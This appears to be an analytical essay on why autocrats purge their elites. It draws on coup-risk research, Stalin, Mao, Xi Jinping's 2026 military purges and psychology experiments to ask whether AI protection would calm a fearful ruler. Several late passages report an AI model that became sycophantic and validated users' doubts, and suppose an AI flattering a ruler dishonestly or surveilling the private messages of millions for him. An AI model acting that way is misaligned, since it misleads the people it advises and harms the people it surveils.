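Suppose the elite has a 10 per cent chance of a successful coup today but would have a 30 per cent chance next year. The ruler can make this temporary weakness last by carrying out a purge of size 2, which brings next year's chance down to 10 per cent. The elite will tolerate the purge because a coup now would be no more likely to succeed than one next year. If the elite's chance is instead 30 per cent today and will be 10 per cent next year, any purge would provoke a coup, so the ruler does nothing.

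To test this, Sudduth used news reports to record purges of military officers and security chiefs by 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. She counted dismissals and demotions as well as harsher measures, but only when the victim was popular with other members of the elite, had criticised the ruler's policies or was suspected of plotting. She left out officers who had fought against the ruler in the coup that brought him to power. Purges took place in 320 of the 3,200 years of rule in the data.

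Sudduth reasoned that a successful coup temporarily protects the leader it puts in power. It shows everyone that enough armed people support him, so potential plotters wait until that information is out of date. For example, Gaafar Nimeiry dismissed three of his fellow conspirators a few months after taking power in Sudan in 1969. One of them later attempted a coup, but other officers refused to join him and it failed.

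Her estimates imply the following odds for a ruler who took power in a coup, compared with one who has been in office just as long but took power another way.

| Year in office | Relative odds of losing power in a coup | Relative odds of purging the military |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The difference in coup risk is statistically reliable only for about the first three years, and the difference in purges for about the first six. In those early years, the rulers who were safer from coups purged more. Rulers who had come to power in other ways purged least at the beginning, when they were in most danger.

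Sudduth also compared each leader's estimated coup risk with the usual level in his country. When the risk fell one percentage point below that level, the odds of a purge rose by roughly 8 to 11 per cent, and rulers were more likely to purge the highest-ranking officers. A one-point fall is large, since she estimated a typical leader's yearly risk at below 2.5 per cent.

This counts against the idea that safer rulers leave their colleagues alone. But Sudduth estimated the danger of a coup from facts such as the ruler's time in office, whether he had a party and how much he spent on the army. She did not measure how much danger he thought he was in, and a ruler may not know that a coup has become less likely.

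### Fear or opportunity

A purge by a strong ruler could mean that he is still afraid, or only that he can now do it at little risk. Some of Sudduth's results fit both explanations. Leaders who had survived a failed coup had about twice the odds of carrying out a purge in a given year. Perhaps the attempt had frightened them, but Sudduth suggests that a failed coup also reveals the ruler's strength and discourages others from resisting him. Leaders who had purged more often were also somewhat more likely to purge again. This counts against the idea that a ruler removes his enemies early and then relaxes, though it could reflect either a suspicious temperament or a habit that had worked for him.

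Opportunity alone can't explain purges, because a ruler also needs a reason to use it. In Sudduth's model, that reason is the danger the elite may pose later. The most he can gain from a purge is proportional to *q* − *p*, the amount by which he expects the elite's chances to recover. If he knew that the elite's present weakness was permanent, he would gain nothing from a purge, and even a small drawback would deter him.

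A calculating ruler might therefore stop purging once AI had made his officials permanently harmless, but a ruler who still thought them just as dangerous as before would continue. Dismissals and arrests look the same under either kind of ruler, so historians need other evidence of what the ruler believed.

Private papers are the most useful evidence of whether a ruler believed his own accusations, because he has less reason to pretend in a note to his police chief than in a speech. He probably didn't believe charges that he dictated himself and joked about, but he probably did believe in a plot if he anxiously asked for more details when nobody else took it seriously. Even private papers can mislead, since a ruler may write them for posterity or to frighten his police chief.

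A ruler's choice of victims also helps show whether he acted from fear, though less than one might expect. Goldring and Matthews (2021) found in *To Purge or Not to Purge?* that dictators are more likely to purge first-generation elites, who are powerful and well connected. But a frightened ruler and a calculating one would both start with such people. Purging someone who could never have replaced him, or whose loss plainly hurts him, is better evidence of fear. Even then, he may have a third motive, since Goldring argues in *Purges* that dictators also purge elites to scapegoat them when the public is angry. A scapegoat may be no threat to the ruler.

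### Stalin after 1945

Stalin had dominated his colleagues since the 1930s, and victory over Germany gave him enormous prestige. Historians working in the Soviet archives have found no convincing evidence of a plot to overthrow him after the war. He was probably as safe from his own elite as any twentieth-century dictator. He still had some of its members killed, though far fewer than in the Great Terror of 1937–38.

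In the Leningrad Affair of 1949–50, Stalin destroyed a group of younger leaders who had risen through the Leningrad party organisation. The most important were Nikolai Voznesensky, who ran economic planning, and Alexei Kuznetsov, a party secretary who supervised the security police. The first accusations were minor. Officials had held a trade fair in Leningrad without proper permission, and someone had falsified votes at a party conference. The regime had abolished the death penalty in 1947 but restored it for traitors in January 1950, and that October it shot Voznesensky, Kuznetsov and four others.

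The Doctors' Plot came next. In January 1953 the Soviet press announced that a group of doctors, most of them Jewish, had murdered two Soviet leaders through harmful medical treatment and planned to kill others. The police had already arrested Vladimir Vinogradov, Stalin's own doctor, and Nikolai Vlasik, the longtime head of his bodyguard. Stalin died in March, and a month later his successors announced that the doctors were innocent and that the police had extracted their confessions illegally.

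Illness may well have made Stalin more suspicious, but it can't explain the suspicion he had already shown when he was much healthier. Alexander Myasnikov, a doctor who attended Stalin on his deathbed, thought that hardened arteries in the brain had developed over several years and had probably made him more suspicious and cruel, the historian Oleg Khlevniuk reports in his 2015 biography.

*The Great Fear* (2016), James Harris's book about the 1930s, puts more weight on false reports. It argues that Stalin sincerely believed in conspiracies because his police and officials kept sending him exaggerated or invented evidence of them. The origins of the Doctors' Plot fit this argument well. In 1951 Mikhail Ryumin, a police investigator in trouble with his superiors, wrote to Stalin that the security minister had covered up a doctor's confession to murder. Stalin had the minister arrested and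 promoted Ryumin. But Stalin also demanded confessions and told interrogators to beat prisoners, so he helped produce the false evidence that alarmed him.

On another reading, Stalin's behaviour after the war followed a political logic. Yoram Gorlizki and Khlevniuk argue in *Cold Peace* (2004) that he deliberately kept his colleagues insecure and broke up any network that might become independent of him. This explains the Leningrad Affair rather well. Voznesensky and Kuznetsov were able, ambitious men with a following, and another Soviet leader, Anastas Mikoyan, recalled in his memoirs that Stalin had spoken of them as possible successors. Stalin was nearly 70 and, like other ageing rulers, had reason to worry about people who would gain from his death.

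The Doctors' Plot is harder to explain as calculation. Stalin could use it against the security police and perhaps against older colleagues, whom he had begun to attack in public. But he was old and sick, and jailing his doctor and the head of his bodyguard was a serious personal risk to take just to keep his colleagues nervous. When he had his final stroke, he lay for hours before his frightened guards went in, and the doctors who eventually came had not treated him before. The simplest explanation is that he really was afraid of his doctors, though he could also have seen how useful the case would be.

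Stephen Kotkin's biography of Stalin suggests why these readings are hard to separate. Its volumes on Stalin's rise and his rule before the German invasion describe a man whose character formed partly through holding power, in a party that had seized a country by force and saw enemies everywhere. On that view, power made Stalin more suspicious, rather than revealing or relieving a fixed amount of suspicion.

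### Mao and Lin Biao

Mao Zedong broke with Lin Biao soon after reaching the height of his power. Lin was defence minister and had supported Mao during the Cultural Revolution, when Mao destroyed most of his rivals in the party leadership. In April 1969 a new party constitution named Lin as Mao's successor. Less than two and a half years later, Lin died with his wife and son when their plane crashed in Mongolia as they fled China.

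The quarrel became serious at a party meeting in the summer of 1970. Lin and his allies wanted to keep the post of head of state, which Mao had said he wanted to abolish, and they attacked one of Mao's favourites. Mao treated this as a bid for power. Over the following year he denounced one of Lin's allies, put his own men into the body that ran the army and reorganised the military command around Beijing, but he did not arrest Lin. In August and September 1971 he toured the provinces and told regional commanders that the struggle was not over. This gradual approach closely matches Sudduth's model, in which a ruler weakens his rivals only as much as they will tolerate.

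The party later announced that Lin had planned to assassinate Mao and seize power. It circulated a document called "Project 571", which it attributed to a group around Lin's son, an air force officer. Many scholars accept that the son discussed a plot, but they disagree about whether his father knew. Frederick Teiwes and Warren Sun, in *The Tragedy of Lin Biao* (1996), describe Lin as a sick and passive man who tried to follow Mao's wishes and had never wanted to be his successor. If they are right, Mao's suspicion may have created the danger he feared by convincing Lin's family that they had to act or run.

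Mao may have distrusted Lin as early as July 1966, when he is supposed to have told his wife, Jiang Qing, in a private letter that Lin's talk of coups made him uneasy. But the party leadership circulated the letter only after Lin's death, when it was useful to show that Mao had never been fooled. Mao could have revised it by then, so it is weaker evidence than a letter found untouched in an archive.

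The choice of victim doesn't settle the matter either. Lin had the army behind him, and officers held close to half the seats on the party's Central Committee. As Mao's named successor, he also had a motive to replace him, so even a completely calm ruler might have wanted to reduce his power. Mao's conduct after 1971 is more informative. He brought back some officials he had purged earlier, including Deng Xiaoping, which an unusually fearful man might not have risked. But he also turned on his prime minister, Zhou Enlai, who was now the second most powerful man in the country, and removed Deng again in 1976, so he still distrusted possible rivals after Lin was gone.

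### Xi Jinping and his generals

Xi Jinping has led China since 2012 and chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. In 2022 the commission had six other members, all generals. By the end of January 2026, five of them had been removed or put under investigation. That month the defence ministry placed the most senior of the five, Zhang Youxia, under investigation along with Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported their formal removal from the state commission on 28 August.

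Xi had seemed to trust Zhang. *Zhang Youxia, top Chinese general purged after 'serious violations of law'* (Mishra, 2026) describes him as a close ally who had stayed in office past the normal retirement age, and one of the few senior generals who had fought in a war. Antena 3's *Val de epurări fără precedent în armata chineză* adds that Zhang's father and Xi's had served together in the Chinese civil war.

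The purge extends far below the commission. At the start of 2023, at least 30 generals and admirals ran China's specialised departments and regional commands. A New York Times analysis in Business Standard's *China's disappearing generals show Xi Jinping's deepening grip on military* (2026) could find only seven generals who still seemed to be active by February 2026. Many of the replacements had also disappeared.

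The most recent news comes from an October 2026 meeting of the party's Central Committee. Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* reports that the party disciplined 34 full and alternate members of the committee and that only 162 of its 205 full members attended. RTP's *China promove general responsável por combate à corrupção militar ao Politburo* reports that 16 of the 34 were from the military and describes the total as a record for recent meetings of this kind. The party also promoted Zhang Shengmin, who used to run the military's anti-corruption investigations, to its Politburo. He and Xi are the only members left on the Central Military Commission.

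*Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, gives both politics and corruption as the official reasons for expelling the two men in September. It accuses them of forming "self-serving cliques", being disloyal to the party and taking huge bribes in return for promotions, but it names no other members of the cliques and describes no particular act of disloyalty.

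These charges could be true. An officer who sells promotions gains subordinates who owe their careers to him, so corruption in an army can become a political threat even if nobody plans a coup. Xi may also have wanted better commanders. Sudduth's *Double-Edged Swords* (2026), which begins with Zhang's fall, argues that leaders who dismiss their top generals may be preparing for war or damaging their own military. The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) concludes that the purge has strengthened Xi's control but raised doubts about whether China is ready to fight, especially over Taiwan.

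Xi seems willing to do serious damage to the army to be rid of these men, which might suggest fear, but he could regard the damage as temporary. The military's newspaper has admitted to "short-term hardships and pain" while promising a stronger force afterwards. UA.News' *Likely new military command chiefs spotted at China’s plenum* relays a Hong Kong report that nine generals wore the insignia of their commands at the October meeting, so he may already be filling some of the gaps.

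Many of the victims were also Xi's appointees. HeadTopics' *中共軍トップ5人が粛清、指導体制麻痺で空席が相次ぐ*, a copy of a Japanese news report, lists among them Zhong Shaojun, who had been an aide to Xi since the 2000s. A ruler who purges such people may be too suspicious to trust anyone, but after more than ten years in power Xi had appointed nearly every senior general, so almost any purge at the top would have removed people he had chosen. The removal of a long-serving personal aide is harder to explain this way, though outsiders don't know what Zhong had done.

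Very little is known about Xi's motives. Historians can read some of Stalin's notes to his police, but nobody outside the Chinese leadership can read Xi's, and none of the generals he removed has given a public account. In January, Antena 3 reported rumours that Xi was removing generals to stop them from building groups around themselves, but described the rumours as unconfirmed. The official charges of September support that idea, but they come from the people who carried out the purge. Xi acted after years of increasing his control and before a party congress in 2027 at which he will probably seek a fourth term. This timing fits Sudduth's theory, but it would also fit if Xi was simply afraid.

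### Rulers who eased off, and the risk that remained

Some autocracies became milder once their rulers were secure. Francisco Franco's regime executed tens of thousands of people during and just after the Spanish Civil War, but far fewer in later decades. Sultan Qaboos of Oman pardoned many of the rebels he defeated in the 1970s and gave some of them government posts. By then Franco had killed, jailed or driven abroad most of his strongest opponents, and Qaboos had won over many of his, so their milder rule doesn't show how safe either man felt.

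The rulers who stayed suspicious also had some reason to. PoliSciData summarises research on autocracies between 1946 and 2010, which found that the kind of danger a ruler faced changed as his power became more personal. Where the ruler had little personal power, insiders removed him in coups that kept the regime in place. Where he had more, they turned to coups that replaced the regime, and where he had the most, they relied increasingly on assassination. It would therefore have been reasonable for an established autocrat to worry less about coups and more about assassination.

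Stalin and Mao had greatly reduced the danger they faced, but each still depended on guards, doctors and officers who could have killed him, and both were old enough for colleagues to be thinking about the succession. Xi, at 73, still needs human soldiers. No ruler's risk has ever fallen close to zero, so we can't tell from history whether rulers who stayed suspicious when the risk was one in a hundred would stay suspicious if it were one in a million.

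## Fearful temperament and the psychology of secure power

In laboratory experiments, psychologists can tell some leaders that nobody can take their position and others that somebody might. This gives the first group a small version of the secure power that no past ruler had. How the results apply to a ruler guarded by AI depends on why rulers are suspicious.

### Three explanations of a ruler's suspicion

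Suspicious people may be more likely to seek power, or to win and keep it. Holding power may make people suspicious. Or rulers may be right about the danger they are in.

| Explanation | The ruler before he took power | The ruler once the danger has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Selection: suspicious people reach power | Already suspicious | Stays about as suspicious as he was |
| Office: power makes people suspicious | No more suspicious than others | Stays suspicious, or gets worse, for as long as he rules |
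| Danger: rulers have real enemies | No more suspicious than others | Relaxes when he has learned that he is safe |

All three could be partly true of the same man. Temperament might also matter only in combination with danger, so that some people are suspicious when they can lose power and at ease when they can't. Such a man would be suspicious throughout his rise, and a biographer would probably attribute this to his character, but the man would relax under AI protection.

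Even strong selection for suspicion could leave most rulers fairly normal. Suppose one in ten contenders for power is exceptionally suspicious, and such people are three times as likely as the others to gain power and keep it. A quarter of established rulers would then be exceptionally suspicious.

### The personalities of autocrats

Dictators don't take personality tests for researchers, who instead ask people who have studied them. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) compared 14 leaders with autocratic tendencies, including Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Viktor Orbán, with 143 other candidates in elections between 2016 and 2019. Scholars of each country's politics rated the candidates from 0 to 4 on eight traits. The two groups differed most clearly on five of the traits.

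| Trait | Autocrats | Other candidates | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 1.2 higher |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 1.0 higher |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 0.9 higher |
| Agreeableness | 1.17 | 1.79 | 0.9 lower |
| Emotional stability | 1.60 | 2.26 | 0.8 lower |

A standard deviation measures how much candidates usually differ from one another. Nai and Toros report smaller gaps than those in the table, about half to two-thirds of a standard deviation, but they used a formula meant for two groups of equal size. The gaps in the table were calculated from their test results with the formula for unequal groups, which makes each gap about 1.7 times as large.

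The eight traits don't include suspicion. Emotional stability comes closest, since anxious people score low on it, but so do people who are just easily upset. Putin scored highest on it among the 14 autocrats and Trump lowest. When Nai and Toros compared the autocrats only with other right-wing candidates, the gap in emotional stability shrank and was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard. The autocrats' high psychopathy scores don't suggest fear either, because many psychologists associate psychopathy with unusually little fear.

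Ratings made at a distance have other weaknesses. About six experts rated each candidate, only one in five invited experts replied, and the questionnaire had just two questions per trait. The raters also knew what the leaders had done. An expert who has watched a president jail journalists may rate him as callous for that reason, in which case the rating doesn't help explain why he jailed them.

Nai and Toros caution against exaggerating the experts' political bias. They cite *Can anyone be objective about Donald Trump* (Nai and Maier, 2019), in which experts and students rated selected politicians very similarly. But both groups could share the same mistakes, since they know these politicians mainly from a distance. *Nuclear psychopathy* (2025) applies expert ratings to Cold War leaders, whose whole careers are now visible, but it too is about psychopathic traits rather than fear.

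These ratings can't separate selection from the effects of office, because the experts made them after the leaders had risen to prominence. All 14 came to power through elections. Nai and Toros left out countries without competitive elections, such as China and North Korea, so their study is only indirectly relevant to a ruler whom nobody can vote out.

### What absolute power might do to a suspicious man

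The political scientist Betty Glad argued in *Why Tyrants Go Too Far* (2002) that absolute power makes malignant narcissists worse. She describes Hitler, Stalin and Saddam Hussein as malignant narcissists, people with a grandiose but fragile view of themselves, little conscience, and a tendency to cruelty and suspicion. These traits can help a man rise to power, while he still has to judge his rivals carefully and notice what he can't get away with. Once he has absolute power, nobody dares to correct him and he begins to act on his fantasies. He overreaches, makes new enemies, and reacts to them with more suspicion and violence.

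AI could weaken part of this cycle by letting a ruler overreach without putting himself in danger, so he would have less reason to fear the enemies he made. But it could strengthen another part by leaving even fewer people able to refuse him, and Glad thinks the lack of correction lets a ruler's judgement decay. If she is right, he might lose touch with reality without ever suffering the defeats that ended Hitler's and Saddam's rule.

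Glad bases her theory on three extreme cases, men she chose because they went too far. Showing that absolute power causes the decline would require comparing them with absolute rulers who kept their judgement, and with people of similar personality who never gained power.

Robert Robins and the psychiatrist Jerrold Post, who used to profile foreign leaders for the CIA, put more weight on a suspicious man's own disposition. In *Political Paranoia* (1997) they describe suspicion as often useful in politics, where rivals do conspire. It becomes paranoia when a person believes everyone's plans centre on him and attributes his own hostility to other people. A paranoid leader can also make his beliefs come true, as Mao may have done with Lin Biao's family.

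Robins and Post list fear of losing one's autonomy among the elements of paranoia. A paranoid ruler who relied on an AI for his safety, his information and perhaps his medical care might fear other people less but be frightened of depending so completely on a machine.

Their diagnoses come from biographies, which makes hindsight a problem. A ruler who arrests ten generals looks paranoid if all of them were innocent, but prudent if one was plotting, even though the reasoning may have been the same in either case.

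### Leaders who could lose their position

Unlike biographies, experiments can compare secure and insecure leaders who are otherwise alike. *The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) reports five experiments, and *Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016) explains how they worked.

Participants first answered questions about how much they wanted dominance, such as whether they liked giving orders, and how much they wanted prestige, meaning respect and admiration. The researchers then put each participant in one of three conditions:

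- A stable leader directed the group, evaluated its members and decided their rewards, and had the researchers' assurance that the roles would not change.
- An unstable leader had the same authority, but the researchers said they might reassign the roles depending on how everyone performed.
- In a control condition, all members had equal authority.

The experimenter then casually mentioned that one group member was especially good at the task. A leader who cared about the result would want to use that person's skill, but an insecure leader might see them as a rival.

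In one experiment, the group had to build a puzzle. Leaders who had a strong desire for dominance and whose positions were unstable tended to give the skilled member a stopwatch and the job of timing the others, while less able people directed and built. In another, more people came than the task needed, and these leaders chose to send the skilled member away and keep someone whom the experimenter had described as fairly inept. In a third, they kept most of the best clues to themselves. Leaders with an equally strong desire for dominance but stable positions did none of this, nor did leaders who mainly wanted prestige.

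Most leaders in the experiments acted in the group's interest. Even the insecure, dominance-seeking ones stopped undermining able members when their group was competing with another. A national ruler with foreign rivals might therefore see a brilliant subordinate as an asset, but a ruler of the whole world would have no outside rival to give him that reason.

In later experiments, leaders contained rivals in subtler ways. Mead and Maner, in *On keeping your enemies close*, found that dominance-seeking leaders whose position was insecure chose to work in the same room as a skilled group member, even though the researchers had told them the group would do better if the two worked apart. When such leaders arranged the chairs in another experiment, they left about 5 inches between themselves and the skilled member, compared with about 25 inches in the control condition. The more they worried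 about being outperformed, the closer they sat. This second experiment included no leaders with a secure position, so it can't show that such leaders would have placed the chairs farther apart.

Charleen Case and Maner reported four experiments in 2014 on how leaders divide their subordinates. Leaders who wanted dominance and whose position was insecure restricted the messages that a skilled member could exchange with the others, while letting less skilled members talk freely. They put the skilled member alone in a room, though they knew the group would work better together. They also chose a way of working that left no time for friendly conversation, and gave the skilled member a partner with a very different personality. Maner and Case report that leaders didn't isolate the skilled member this way when their position was safe.

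These experiments measured what leaders did to a possible rival, which is only indirect evidence of suspicion. *Leader power, power stability, and interpersonal trust* (Mooijman, van Dijk and colleagues, 2019) measured trust itself in three experiments and a field study. People in an unstable position of power trusted others less because they worried more about losing that power. According to Rice Business' *Unstable leaders mistrust coworkers*, leaders who felt secure did not show the same suspicion.

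Together, the results suggest that real danger is the main cause of suspicion and that temperament determines who reacts badly to it. Maner and Case go further and suggest that unstable power may corrupt people more than absolute power does. This is close to what the defender of secure power claimed in the 2026 debate, and it is the best experimental support for that claim.

### When secure leaders behave badly

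A leader can feel threatened even when his position is secure. In *When the Boss Feels Inadequate* (2009), Nathanael Fast and Serena Chen found that people became more aggressive when they both had power and felt incompetent, but not when only one of these was true. In four studies, they measured people's power at work, assigned power in the laboratory, or asked people to remember having it. One study measured aggression by how loud a noise participants chose for a stranger to hear after a wrong answer. The aggression disappeared when the researchers boosted participants' self-worth.

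A ruler with a superhuman AI adviser might have good reason to feel incompetent, because he would know that it understood war, economics and his own ministers far better than he did. Nobody could remove him for this, but on Fast and Chen's account he might still become aggressive toward people beneath him. Praise reduced such aggression in their experiments, and an AI could supply it without limit, though perhaps not honestly.

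Power can also make people greedier when nobody threatens it. In an experiment by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015), leaders divided real money between themselves and followers who could not remove them. Leaders with more followers and more options took more at the group's expense. This finding concerns greed rather than fear, so it doesn't contradict Maner and Mead, but it counts against the broader idea that people with secure power will generally behave well.

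### How far students can stand for dictators

The participants in such experiments are often students working for course credit or a small payment. The most domineering student in a group of a hundred may be nothing like a man who has fought his way to the top of a violent party. If the link between dominance and bad behaviour changes at the extremes, these experiments would not show the change.

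*Fear of losing power corrupts those who wield it* (Wisse, Rus and colleagues, 2019) provides limited evidence from working managers. It combined a scenario experiment with two field studies of leaders and their subordinates. Leaders who were more afraid of losing power behaved more selfishly, especially in competitive organisations. In the field studies, however, selfish behaviour could have caused the fear, since managers who cheat their staff have good reason to fear losing their jobs.

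Another problem is that the laboratory stakes were low. An unstable leader risked losing only a role that he would have had to give up at the end of the session anyway. A ruler who risks death would probably react more strongly while the danger lasted, but a fear that strong may also take longer to fade than mild worry about a puzzle task.

The experiments also compared leaders who were secure from the start with different leaders who were insecure throughout. None of the experiments described here made a leader safe after he had been frightened for some time, which is the history an AI-protected ruler would have. A more useful experiment would keep leaders under threat for several sessions, then guarantee their position and measure how quickly they began to trust the skilled member again.

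Most importantly, the stable leaders had no reason to doubt the researchers, who had no stake in the outcome. Once they were told their position was safe, they both were secure and felt secure. The experiments are therefore evidence that people who believe they are secure behave better. A ruler would have to get the same assurance from engineers, relatives or the AI itself, and he might distrust all of them.

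The findings may also be less solid than their number suggests. Several come from Maner's laboratory, and most later studies used new designs instead of repeating the old ones exactly. Mooijman and colleagues did find the same effect with different samples and measures. But in 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, repeated 100 psychology experiments published in 2008, and only 36 per cent gave a statistically significant result the second time. The figure was about 23 per cent for experiments from the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, which published Maner and Mead's paper in 2010. Effects that depend on a combination of factors did particularly badly, and Maner and Mead's main finding depends on both dominance and instability.

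*Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review of the field, raises the further concern that many experiments on power may have revealed to participants what the researchers expected. A student who is told that she could lose her role, and then that another group member is unusually talented, might guess that the researchers are testing whether she feels threatened.

Studies of students are still evidence that fear of losing power makes ordinary people less trusting, and that removing the threat prevents this. But they are much weaker evidence about a ruler who was afraid for twenty years before anyone made him safe.

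### Why a belief in enemies can outlast the enemies

Some people firmly believe that others mean to harm them, whatever the evidence. When the belief is false, psychiatrists call it a persecutory delusion. Nobody can diagnose a ruler from his biography, but research on patients helps explain how fear can persist after the danger has gone.

One reason is that precautions prevent people from learning that they are safe. A man who thinks that strangers want to attack him stays at home, nobody attacks him, and he concludes that staying at home saved him. The clinical psychologist Daniel Freeman and colleagues found in 2007 that 96 of 100 patients with persecutory delusions had taken such precautions in the previous month. A ruler takes far more of them. If he changes bedrooms every night, each year he survives can look to him like proof that the precaution works.

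Suspicious people may also interpret a lack of evidence in a way that protects the belief. Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that his ministers are plotting, and a thorough investigation finds nothing. What he concludes depends on how he thinks plotters and innocent people behave:

| What the ruler assumes | His estimate after the investigation |
|---|---|
| The police would catch 90 per cent of plots | 2 per cent |
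| Clever plotters would escape 95 per cent of the time | 19 per cent |
| Clever plotters would escape 95 per cent of the time, and half of all innocent ministers would have some small disloyalty on record | 32 per cent |

In the last case, the clean result makes him more suspicious because he thinks only plotters would be so careful. His arithmetic is correct in all three cases. More investigation won't help him unless he changes his assumptions. He may have learned those assumptions during years when real plotters did hide well.

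In a trial published in 2016, Freeman put 30 patients with persecutory delusions in virtual reality scenes of places that frightened them, such as a crowded underground train. Half of them practised dropping their defences, for example by looking directly at other passengers, and the rest kept them up. Conviction in the delusion fell by about 22 percentage points more in the group that dropped them. The trial was small and measured a short-term change, but it suggests that even delusional fear can lessen when people face what frightens them without their usual defences.

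A ruler would find this treatment hard to accept. A patient who lowers his guard on a train is very unlikely to come to harm, but a ruler who dismisses his food taster may really have enemies. AI would help, since it could guard him discreetly while he gave up visible precautions one at a time.

He could also feel secure while still believing that people hate him. A persecutory fear requires believing that others have both the motive and the means to harm him, and AI would remove only the means. A man who is convinced that the whole city wants him dead can still sleep well if he is equally convinced that nobody can get past the guards.

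### Age and a failing memory

A ruler who was calm at fifty may no longer be calm by eighty. In a 2005 review of 55 studies, Susan Ropacki and Dilip Jeste found that about 36 per cent of people with Alzheimer's disease had delusions. These often begin with everyday mistakes. For example, someone forgets where she put her purse and decides that her daughter has stolen it.

An ageing ruler could make the same mistake about his AI, because each lapse of memory would look to him like evidence of tampering. If he forgot that he had ordered it to move troops, he would think they had moved without his order. The AI could show him a recording of the order, but if he was sure he had never given it, he might conclude that someone had faked the recording.

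Weaker senses may have a similar effect. Philip Zimbardo and colleagues reported in 1981 that students they had hypnotized into partial deafness became more suspicious if they didn't know why they couldn't hear. The experiment had only 18 participants, so it is suggestive at best. Still, an old man who often sees people murmuring and can't catch the words might well wonder what they are hiding.

Courtiers often make a ruler's decline harder to treat. In *When Illness Strikes the Leader* (1993), Post and Robins describe how a sick leader and his inner circle can come to depend on each other to hide his illness, because both would lose power if it became known. AI might remove that motive for secrecy, and better medicine might prevent dementia. But the ruler would still have to let doctors examine his brain before he became too suspicious of them, as Stalin apparently did.

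### Worry about what other people think

A reader of the 2026 debate objected that many people are already physically safe but still anxious, because they worry about what others think of them. The reader suggested that a dictator might have the same worry and try to control culture and opinion so that people kept admiring him.

The defender agreed that such worries would remain, but said they are far milder than knowing that if you are overthrown, your enemies will torture you and your family to death. The worries might even do some good, since the easiest way for a ruler with superintelligent AI to be popular would be to give people what they want. He could instead have the AI make everybody admire him, which the defender thought need not be very harmful, though it would be an odd way to satisfy a wish for approval. The defender also conceded that cruelty can win status with some audiences.

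The reply is convincing about the strength of the emotion. Few people would kill to avoid embarrassment, while many would kill to save their children from torture. But a ruler whom nobody can resist gives up very little by punishing someone, so a weak motive might be enough. He could quickly have someone arrested for an overheard insult that an ordinary person would have to put up with.

Research on prestige also suggests that wanting admiration can cause harm. Leaders who wanted prestige behaved well in Maner and Mead's experiments, where helping the group was a good way to earn respect. But a 2021 paper by Case, Maner and colleagues, included in Maner's *Publications*, describes prestige-seeking leaders as hypervigilant to subtle signs of disapproval. In Stone's *Why bad bosses sabotage their teams*, Maner mentions preliminary evidence that such leaders will undermine the group's goals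 to keep their subordinates' respect. A ruler like this might give his subjects excellent hospitals and still be unable to tolerate mockery.

He might also never be satisfied. Xenophon's Hiero complains that honours from frightened people are not real honours. An AI-protected ruler could not be sure that anyone's praise was sincere either, unless he had the AI read people's private messages, and those might show that the praise was insincere.

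### Whether an honest AI could calm him

Conversation with an AI can weaken people's belief in conspiracies. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans talk to an AI model about a conspiracy theory they believed in, and the model responded to the evidence each person gave. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A ruler who responded in the same way would go from being 50 per cent sure that his brother was plotting to about 40 per cent sure.

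That might not be enough to save the brother. The ruler would also be harder to persuade than Costello's participants, who had no particular reason to think the AI was part of the conspiracy.

An honest AI might also alarm him. Suppose it monitors 50 million subjects and finds that one in a hundred said last year that they wished he were dead. An ordinary dictator never learns such a figure. The AI could add that none of these 500,000 people has any means of killing him, which would reassure a calm ruler, but a fearful one might remember only the number. To calm him without lying, the AI would do better to talk about what people can do than about what they wish, and to leave out names unless he asked.

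He would probably ask. He might also come to dislike an adviser that kept telling him his fears were groundless, and order it to treat them as reasonable. An AI can make this mistake without being ordered to. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its model GPT-4o too agreeable. The company said the model had validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. An adviser like that could reinforce a ruler's suspicions every time he discussed them.

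The defender in the 2026 debate expected a ruler to be happy eventually, because he could ask his AI how to become so. The AI might well recommend something that worked, such as therapy, a drug or a gradual reduction in his precautions. But Maner, Gailliot and colleagues argued in 2012 that *Dispositional Anxiety Blocks the Psychological Effects of Power*, so an anxious ruler could need such treatment more than other rulers. He would also have the most trouble accepting it, because he would believe that vigilance had kept him alive and that an assassin would want him to be less vigilant.

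A fearful ruler's best chance of feeling secure may be to accept treatment while he still trusts the AI. If he were only moderately anxious, he could test its advice on small matters, such as eating one meal a week without a taster, and trust it more each time nothing bad happened. A ruler who already suspected the AI would not trust it enough to begin, and he could order it never to mention treatment again.

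## How suspicion turns into repression, and what AI would change

A ruler who remains afraid has to decide whom to act against and what to do to them. Both decisions depend on what he knows about the people around him. He has trouble learning much about them, because people who fear a ruler hide what they think of him.

### Why a feared ruler learns so little

In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, the economist Ronald Wintrobe (1998) argues that the more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn about who really supports him. His example is the Roman emperor Nero, who was proudest of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him every prize from their music contests, and some of their delegates begged him to sing after dinner and applauded loudly. Nero decided that only the Greeks deserved to hear him, but he couldn't tell whether they liked his music, since people who hated it would have clapped just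 as hard. Wintrobe concludes that the more powerful a dictator is, the more reason he has to be afraid.

Hidden opinions can also bring a government down without warning. The economist Timur Kuran argues in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) that people who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition seems weak. A minor event that makes the opposition look slightly stronger can lead many of them to join it. His later article *Now out of Never* applies this to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people had hidden their feelings so well that the revolutions surprised even those who took part.

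For example, suppose all 100 people in a town hate the ruler. One of them will protest alone, another will join once one person is protesting, a third once two are, and so on, until the whole town is in the street. If the police arrest the first protester the night before, nobody comes out. The town looks equally calm beforehand in both cases, so a ruler can have a sound reason to arrest a single critic who looks harmless.

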